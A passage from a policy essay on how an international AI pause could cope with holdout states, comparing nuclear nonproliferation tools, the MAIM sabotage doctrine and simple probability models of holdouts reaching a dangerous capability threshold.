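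Members would also need to estimate g. A supervised laboratory could train small models every few months with the latest published methods and record how much compute the models needed to reach a fixed score. If the requirement was hardly falling, members could assume that a holdout needed nearly as many chips as before. If it was still falling threefold a year, they would have to lower the compute cap or search for smaller sites. The laboratory would be doing research close to what the pause prohibited, so members would have to restrict access to its results.

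Governments would also have to decide in advance how small a gap should worry them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down comfortably, and getting no clear answer. Without an agreed figure, one impressive release from a holdout could start a rush to leave the pause, even if private tests later found the model well behind, as they did with Kimi K3's hacking ability.

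## Inducements, denial and force: what moves a holdout

If a holdout began to close the gap, the members of a pause could leave it, offer the holdout something for joining, cut off its supplies, or attack its project. Governments have tried the last three on countries that wanted nuclear weapons, and the results depended heavily on why each country wanted them.

### Civilian help

The United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s through its Atoms for Peace programme. Robichaud notes in his Asterisk essay that this trade also spread the ability to make bomb fuel. India is the clearest example, since the plutonium in its 1974 device came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

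A coalition that shipped chips to a reluctant government would run the same risk. MIRI's offer of time on the coalition's own clusters is safer, because the chips stay where members can switch them off. The offer would be a stronger reason to join if the coalition also kept outsiders from renting those chips.

### Alliance guarantees

Protection by a superpower reduced states' desire for a bomb more directly. According to Robichaud, allies of either superpower got protection in exchange for giving up their nuclear ambitions.

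West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the deal that brought it into NATO. It still discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958, until de Gaulle ended the talks. American troops and nuclear weapons on German soil made a German bomb less necessary, and from the late 1960s West Germany had a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. It signed the NPT in 1969.

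In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Satō, told the American ambassador that it was only common sense to have nuclear weapons if others had them. The following month, President Johnson assured him that the United States would defend Japan. Japan signed the NPT in 1970.

Soon after the United States weakened its security guarantee to South Korea by withdrawing about 20,000 troops in 1971, President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme. He arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France, but cancelled the purchase in 1976 after Washington warned him that he was putting American protection and reactor financing at risk. The guarantee gave Washington influence over him partly because Washington could withdraw it.

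Ukraine got much less for giving up the Soviet weapons on its soil. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but nobody promised to defend them. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. A government asked to give up its AI programme in exchange for a promise would probably ask whether other states were promising to defend it or only to respect its borders.

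### What an AI guarantee could offer

Some governments would want frontier AI mainly because they feared a rival's. A coalition could help them repair vulnerable software in hospitals and power grids, share intelligence with them about hostile AI projects, and promise a joint response to any AI-assisted attack. There is a partial precedent for such a promise, since NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its collective defence commitment.

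A security guarantee from the members of an AI pause would be harder to keep than a nuclear guarantee. The United States kept improving its nuclear weapons while it protected Japan, but the members of a pause would have stopped improving their AI. If a holdout with a better system attacked, they would have to rely on their existing models and ordinary military forces. The guarantee would therefore be most convincing early in a pause, before any outsider had moved ahead.

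A coalition could also give new members a say in when the pause ends. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting their halt, such as a record of several years of solving alignment problems. But their draft leaves the decision to the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Other members could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to adopt their proposals.

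This resembles the arrangement France objected to in the NPT. Giving other governments a vote on ending the pause would cost the founders no money and might attract those that suspect the two powers of planning to resume when it suits them. But the founders would have to give up some control, and if too many governments had a vote, the pause could become very hard to end.

None of this would do much for the United States or China, because no stronger power could offer to protect them. Each would want limits on the other instead.

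### Sanctions and chip embargoes

According to Robichaud, sanctions have a mixed record in the hardest nuclear cases, but the threat of them has deterred other states. These findings are consistent because countries that feared sanctions had a reason never to start a weapons programme, so governments mostly imposed sanctions on countries that had already decided to accept them.

MIRI cites the "crippling sanctions" on North Korea as a good example of how to treat a country that defies the rules. The sanctions punished North Korea but did not stop it, as Scher and colleagues concede.

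Sanctions can also be short-lived. The United States imposed them on India after its 1998 nuclear tests and lifted most within about three years because it wanted better relations. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main export rule after India agreed to put its civilian reactors under inspection. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. An AI holdout with a large market might reasonably expect similar treatment if it waited.

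An embargo on chips could work better than most nuclear sanctions against a country that imports them. North Korea had its own uranium and built its own reactor, whereas a Gulf state that lost its suppliers could not replace its chips. It could still use the ones it had, possibly for years. To shorten that time, Scher and colleagues mention a licensing scheme in which new chips would stop working unless several coalition members kept approving their use. The importer would then need the coalition's cooperation, much as the owner of a power reactor needs fuel. The coalition would have to arrange this before selling the chips, and a buyer that foresaw a dispute might prefer a less capable chip that needed no such approval.

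Denial puts much less pressure on China, which makes its own chips. American chip controls also already apply to China, so a coalition would have less left to threaten it with. Wider trade sanctions would also hurt the countries imposing them, and China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons require.

The existing chip controls might be more useful as something to lift. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, for example, Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions. But CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* notes that the deal began to unravel after President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. China would want some assurance that a later president could not restore the controls once Chinese developers had stopped work. American critics would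 object that China could leave the pause and keep the chips it had already received.

### The decision not to attack China

In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied ways to stop China's nuclear programme, including sabotage and air strikes. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

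Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. On 15 September the president's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike and preferred to let China test, but they were still willing to discuss joint action with Moscow. The Soviet ambassador showed no interest, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

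American analysts had expected the bomb to contain plutonium, but debris from the test showed that it used uranium. The officials had therefore been discussing an attack without knowing clearly where the bomb material came from.

The United States could wait because it would remain far stronger than China for many years. Members of a pause could also decide to wait if a holdout's models were slightly better than theirs, but they would be much less likely to do so if they believed the holdout was close to superintelligence.

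### Israel's strike on Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. The UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously.

Defenders of the strike say it closed off Iraq's route to a plutonium bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard to secretly use the reactor to make bomb material.

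The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqi scientists, found that Israel's strike gained time by forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. In her account, it also made Iraq more determined and led it to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed, which made its work harder to detect. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

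### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. According to unnamed sources in the Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, American intelligence agencies thought before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards put the time at nine months to a year.

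A second war began on 28 February 2026. Two months later the estimate had not changed, partly because the attacks had concentrated on conventional military targets. According to CNA, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in November 2025 that the first strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to get a weapon, but that a country with the necessary knowledge could rebuild. Before the strikes, the IAEA had found no sign of a systematic weapons programme.

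Inspectors know far less about Iran's nuclear material than they did before June 2025. Until then they visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, but Iran has since kept them out of the bombed sites. As of 13 November 2026, they could not locate or check 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes.

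The attacks have not made Iran more willing to compromise either, at least so far. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) describes a July US assessment that further strikes would probably not soften Iran's demands. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

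Iran might now leave the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament are discussing withdrawal, and a powerful clerical body called for the same debate on 12 November. Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that the foreign ministry says it has received no decision to withdraw and that Iran still considers itself bound by the treaty.

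An AI coalition could lose its inspectors' access in the same way if it bombed a data centre they had visited. Other governments might refuse to declare their sites if they thought the declarations could be used to choose targets. But a strike could set back an AI project further than the strikes on Iran set back its nuclear programme. A country under a chip embargo could not easily replace thousands of destroyed chips, whereas Iran's uranium may have survived underground.

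### The draft agreement's ladder

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets out what a member may do if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start.

1. It would normally begin with trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
2. If those failed, it could take "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging the project with cyberattacks, seizing its chips, and using military force to destroy hardware or disable facilities.

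In an emergency, a member could go straight to the second step. It would have to limit harm to civilians and state publicly what it had targeted and when it would stop. It could not use the threat as a pretext for annexing territory or changing a government. The attacks would have to end once the coalition verified that the threat was gone.

Under the draft, the Executive Council reviews an attack afterwards, but its approval is not required beforehand. The council can recommend sanctions against a member that misused the power to attack. Because it acts only by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

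Members also agree not to retaliate against a legitimate Protective Action or treat it as aggression. A holdout has not agreed to this, so it would see such an action on its territory as an ordinary attack. Many international lawyers would probably agree, because the UN Charter's right of self-defence applies when an armed attack occurs. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the danger could justify acting before one occurs. They state the threat of force explicitly, though similar agreements usually leave it implicit, because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what to expect.

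### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival states could restrain one another without a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would have a reason to act whether they expected the state to succeed or to lose control of its AI, since either could threaten their survival.

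The sabotage could escalate in stages:

1. Spies learn about the project from its staff, messages and devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons strike the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default situation because large AI projects are easier to damage than to protect. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

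MAIM has no members, so it has no holdouts. It also restrains less than a pause would, because a state could keep improving its models until a rival judged the danger unacceptable. Since the paper appeared in March 2025, American companies have trained much stronger models, and there is no public evidence that a foreign government sabotaged any of them. Rivals may not have thought those models dangerous enough to sabotage, they may have been less able or willing to interfere than the theory assumes, or they may have succeeded in secret.

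### Objections to relying on sabotage

Sabotage could start a war. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, and even Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, responded to the 2026 war by choking off a route that carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the danger by using cyberattacks where possible, putting data centres far from cities and making each stage of escalation clear in advance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence carries this risk but points out that an unrestrained race does too. That is a fair comparison with racing, but a less persuasive reason to prefer sabotage to an agreement with inspections.

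It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Nuclear deterrence responds to the use of a nuclear weapon, which is easy to recognise, but governments disagree about which AI projects are dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM would work only if the main governments all believed in it already, and that someone may always fail to get the message. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds among the problems with no neat technical solution. They hope the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections, which could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. A pause has an advantage here because a compute cap at least gives everyone a numerical threshold.

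Training runs often fail by themselves, which helps a secret saboteur avoid blame. But a government that doesn't realise it has been attacked won't be deterred by it, and one whose training run fails by accident might blame a rival and retaliate.

The last objection is that there may be no single target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. As algorithms improve, a developer could use smaller clusters, perhaps spread over many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a coalition could then still halt production of new chips but could not find every hidden cluster. An attack would also come too late if the developer had already copied a finished model.

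Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and suggest that AI systems could eventually carry out inspections without revealing secrets. One of their options, threatening unrelated targets, doesn't require finding the chips but is the most likely to lead to a wider war. Sabotage could therefore more plausibly protect a short pause than a long one.

### Which holdouts each tool could move

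| Holdout | Most promising tools | What could make them fail |
|---|---|---|
| Middle power that fears a rival's AI | Defensive help and a vote on ending the pause | It doubts that the coalition would defend it |
| Country that depends on imported chips | Supervised computing, backed by an embargo | It finds another supplier or already has a large stock |
| China | Matching American limits and relief from chip controls | It expects Washington to break the deal |
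| United States | Matching Chinese limits that inspectors can check | Its leaders want to extend their lead |
| Small state with one known project | An embargo first, then sabotage or seizure | The coalition acts after the model has been copied |

Inducements look most promising for governments that want safety or economic benefits, because a coalition can supply some of both. They would do little to sway a government convinced that superintelligence would give it lasting dominance, since nothing a coalition could offer would be worth as much to it. An embargo might still stop such a government if it imported its chips.

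If the holdout were the American or Chinese government, outsiders could probably only delay its AI project through sabotage. A delay would be worthwhile if the government's leaders were likely to change their minds or leave office soon. Otherwise the attackers would have to keep sabotaging a nuclear-armed state, which would learn from each attack how to protect its next project.

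## When one holdout is enough to defeat a pause

If inducements, embargoes and sabotage all failed to move a holdout, the members of a pause would have to decide whether to continue it. Their decision would depend on what they wanted from the pause and how capable the holdout was.

### Total effort and the weakest link

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett distinguished between kinds of goods that benefit every country, including those that did nothing to provide them. For some of these goods, such as a stable climate, only the total effort matters. A country that refuses to cut its emissions makes the result worse roughly in proportion to how much it emits. A review of Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro can stay out of a climate agreement without doing much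 harm.

For other goods, the result depends on whichever country does least. Barrett calls these weakest-link goods, and his clearest example is wiping out a disease. As long as smallpox survived in one country, it could return to all the others.

A single holdout can defeat a pause meant to prevent superintelligence, but only if that country or company could build it. The other aims of a pause are less vulnerable to holdouts.

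| Aim of the pause | A holdout many years behind | A holdout close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent superintelligence | Tolerable while it stays far behind | One may be enough to defeat the pause |
| Gain time for safety research | Little effect | Sets a deadline for the research |
| Limit social and military disruption | Little effect | Members can still protect their workers, but may face new weapons |

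The comparison with disease is limited because eradication requires every affected country to do something, whereas a pause requires capable developers to refrain from something they may want to do. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* covers weakest links and agreements about what states should not do in separate chapters.

The last country's incentives may therefore be very different for AI than for smallpox. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one could stop paying for vaccination as soon as it did the same. Barrett estimates that the world gained $459 for every extra dollar spent on eradication, and the programme still nearly failed. With AI, the last holdout could gain the most by continuing, because all its competitors would have stopped. It would have a strong reason to join only if it feared its own system at least as much as it wanted the lead.

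Barrett doubts that an ordinary treaty suits weakest-link goods, because it binds only the states that choose to join. The World Health Organization's health regulations instead bind every member that does not explicitly reject them. A similar rule for AI would bring in indifferent governments, but a determined holdout could still opt out.

### Why the NPT survives a few outsiders

The NPT has lasted more than fifty years with nuclear-armed states outside it. Each new arsenal made nuclear war somewhat more likely, but the older nuclear powers could still deter an attack with their own weapons. North Korea's bombs probably protect it from invasion, for example, but they have not let it dictate to its neighbours. The treaty can therefore be useful even if it only keeps the number of nuclear-armed states small.

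This tolerance is risky, since one outsider could start a catastrophic war. But a bomb normally does nothing until somebody decides to use it, and a government that expects retaliation has a strong reason not to.

Retaliation would not restrain a superintelligence that its developers could no longer control. The holdout's own government might want to stop it as much as everyone else. Other countries' models would be little help because the pause would have kept them far less capable. MIRI concludes that one reckless outside project could "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states".

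If the holdout kept control of its superintelligence, other governments would at least have someone to negotiate with or threaten. They might still lose a great deal, but the pause would have failed differently, by giving one country a large advantage.

### Why cheating pays more near zero

Some sceptics of an AI treaty argue that cheating becomes more rewarding as the permitted number of weapons approaches zero. Suppose two rivals agree to keep 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one secretly builds 800 more. It now has 1.8 times as many, but its rival can still destroy its cities. If they had agreed on zero, the cheater could use the same 800 warheads to threaten its rival without fearing nuclear retaliation. The sceptics think this is why American and Russian treaties have always left both sides with large arsenals.

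A holdout could gain the same advantage openly. If every other developer gave up dangerous AI, none of them would match the one that continued.

However, members of an AI cap would keep their existing models, so a holdout with a slightly better model would be like the country with 1,800 warheads facing one with 1,000. It would be like the country with 800 facing none only if its system crossed a threshold beyond which older models were no defence. The argument that one holdout is enough to defeat a pause is therefore strongest if superintelligence is a sharp threshold.

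Members might also be able to restart. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a leading country pauses for 36 months while a follower secretly keeps working and overtakes the leader's frozen models. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the leader's computing power keeps growing during the pause and that the leader is much better at research. A longer halt that also banned research, such as the one MIRI wants, would leave members less able to recover.

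Deterring a cheater is also easier than reliably stopping one. In an example with invented payoffs, Gan finds that a 32 percent chance of catching a secret project in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But if a government tried anyway, the project would succeed about two times in three. Those odds may be good enough for a limit on warheads, where one violation changes little, but they are a poor safeguard against a system that must never be built.

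### Illustration: five holdouts with small chances

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose five holdouts each have a 2 percent chance per year of crossing a danger point, meaning a level of capability at which their developers might lose control. Suppose also that these chances are independent of one another.

Each holdout has a 98 percent chance of staying below the danger point in a given year. The chance that at least one of them crosses it that year is

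1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent.

Over ten years, all five have to avoid it every year, which makes fifty chances to cross. The probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

If the coalition persuaded four of the five to join, the ten-year figure would fall to 18 percent. Each country that joins makes the pause safer, but the danger from holdouts reaches zero only when all five have joined.

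The holdouts' chances would probably not be independent. If all five needed the same breakthrough and would either cross together or not at all, the ten-year chance of at least one crossing would be 18 percent, the same as for a single holdout. But if one holdout published a better training method or released a model, the others' chances would rise, and the combined chance could exceed 64 percent.

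The yearly chance would probably change too. If it started at 2 percent and rose by one percentage point a year as algorithms improved, the ten-year figure for five independent holdouts would be about 97 percent. If a chip embargo gradually weakened their projects, the ten-year figure could be far below 64 percent.

Crossing the danger point might not end in disaster either. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe when a state races to superintelligence, based on surveys of AI researchers. If each crossing carried that risk, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years in the original example would be about 13 percent. This is much lower than 64 percent, but few governments would knowingly accept it.

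### Illustration: one holdout behind a frozen frontier

The time a single holdout needs is easier to estimate if we measure its progress against the frontier before the pause. Let L be how many months it is behind the best models when the members stop. Let D be how far the danger point lies beyond those models, in months of progress at the old pace. Let s be the holdout's speed, where 1 means that it advances as fast as the frontier used to. It reaches the danger point after

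(L + D) / s months.

If L is 7 months, about the average measured lag of Chinese models, and D is 12, a holdout that keeps up the old pace reaches the danger point in 19 months. At a quarter of that pace, it takes 76 months, a little over six years. The table also shows the results for a danger point three years away instead of one.

| Speed of the holdout (s) | Danger point 12 months beyond the frontier | Danger point 36 months beyond the frontier |
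|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 months | 43 months |
| 0.5 | 38 months | 86 months |
| 0.25 | 76 months | 172 months |

Finke recommends an initial pause of five years, with a possible two-year extension. With L at 7 and D at 12, the first five years would be safe only if the holdout worked at less than about a third of the old pace. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, so one capable holdout could change the terms for everyone else.

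Assumption D is the weakest. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from today's frontier AI to superintelligence, so members could not calculate a reliable deadline.

Assuming a constant speed is also unrealistic, because a holdout would slow down as it ran out of ideas to copy. In Gan's scenario, a follower that starts 6 months behind gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader halts. Suppose our holdout covers the first 7 months of progress at a speed of 0.5 and the next 12 at 0.25. It would take 14 months to catch up and another 48 to reach the danger point, for a total of 62 months.

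Other changes could make the holdout faster. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so if both countries paused and the follower secretly resumed two years later, it would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. A holdout under a chip embargo would not have that advantage, but it could still speed up if AI took over much of its research. Working at full speed, Gan's leading country takes about 15 months to get halfway from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms scientists in every field, and about three months to cover the other half. A holdout that looked slow for years could therefore become dangerous quickly.

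### The case for a leaky pause

Supporters of a pause can accept that a holdout would eventually catch up and still want the extra time for researchers to study existing models and for governments to prepare for stronger ones.

Gan's scenario gives this argument some support. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. It falls to 27 percent if both pause for 12 months and do safety research, and to 29 percent if only the leader does so. The holdout therefore removes very little of the benefit of a 12-month pause. But after 12 months the holdout catches up with the leader, which then has to restart or fall behind.

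These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took some of the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed others, such as the follower learning about safety half as fast as the leader.

The benefit also depends on what happens when the first country finishes. The 29 percent figure assumes that the danger then ends everywhere, perhaps because the winner can defend the rest of the world. If it can't, the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too. A pause can give the careful country time to get its own system right, but that may not protect anyone from a careless one. Even after both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if the first to finish ends the danger and 79 percent if it doesn't.

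### The case that a leaky pause does harm

A pause that only careful developers joined could let the least careful one take the lead. MIRI warns that this would raise the odds of war or extinction and require more intrusive countermeasures. It adds that companies outside the coalition could expect huge profits from getting close to superintelligence but would not pay for the damage if they lost control of it. MIRI still thinks control of the chips would make a partial agreement workable.

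Roussel and colleagues call one version of this problem "Subversion". In their model of two competing states, the leader fears losing control of superintelligence and is confident enough in its lead to pause. The state behind it is less worried about a catastrophe and races, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake.

In the same model, a holdout might stop by itself if it thinks losing control of AI would be harmful enough, because pausing would then be its best choice even if its rival continued. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for such a pause at present, but they also think governments' fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. Their model has only two states, so it can't show whether two states that trusted each other would still pause if a third continued.

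Gan's scenario also shows how a slowdown can backfire. One rule slows the leader's development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. This lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the global risk rises from 80 to 97 percent. The rule slows the leader late in development, when the systems are most dangerous, and lets a follower that has learned less about safety catch up.

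In this scenario, a short halt early on helps, but a long slowdown near the end does harm. If that is true more generally, members facing a holdout should use their lead early and be ready to restart. This advice is reasonable for a pause meant to buy time, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks no country can yet build superintelligence safely.

### If the feared threshold does not exist

Both of these arguments assume that a much more capable AI could suddenly put everyone in danger. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policy should start from this assumption. If AI's capabilities and risks grow gradually, a holdout can't defeat a pause all at once. The holdout would gain customers and perhaps a military advantage, and its rivals could respond over several years, though they would also have had less reason to pause in the first place.

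Many governments will probably be unsure who is right, and that uncertainty could push them toward either pausing or racing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive, because a state is less confident that it would gain anything by racing. Barrett found a less helpful effect in climate negotiations, where countries that don't know exactly where catastrophe begins tend to promise too little and then do less than they promised, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012). AI developers unsure where the danger point lies might likewise each decide that one more improvement is safe.

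### What evidence would decide between them

The case for a leaky pause depends on how much progress safety researchers can make with existing models. Developers could test this before a pause by having a group work only on older models, then checking whether its methods still control newer ones. If they do, even a year's delay could be valuable. If the methods fail with each new generation, researchers might need the stronger models that a pause would forbid, and extra time would help much less.

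Whether a pause with a holdout does harm depends largely on how fast the holdout improves once it has nobody to copy, and whether it tests its models before using them. A slow holdout that adopted the members' safety methods would make the pause less effective, but probably not disastrous. If the holdout were fast and ignored those methods, members would have a good reason to end the pause early, unless they could stop its project.

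The dispute over the threshold is harder to settle. Researchers could test successive models on the abilities that matter most, such as evading human control and doing AI research unaided. Steady, predictable gains would support the view that AI is a normal technology, but they could not rule out a sudden jump later, which would support those who fear a threshold. During a pause, members would not be training stronger models, so much of the new evidence would have to come from the holdout.
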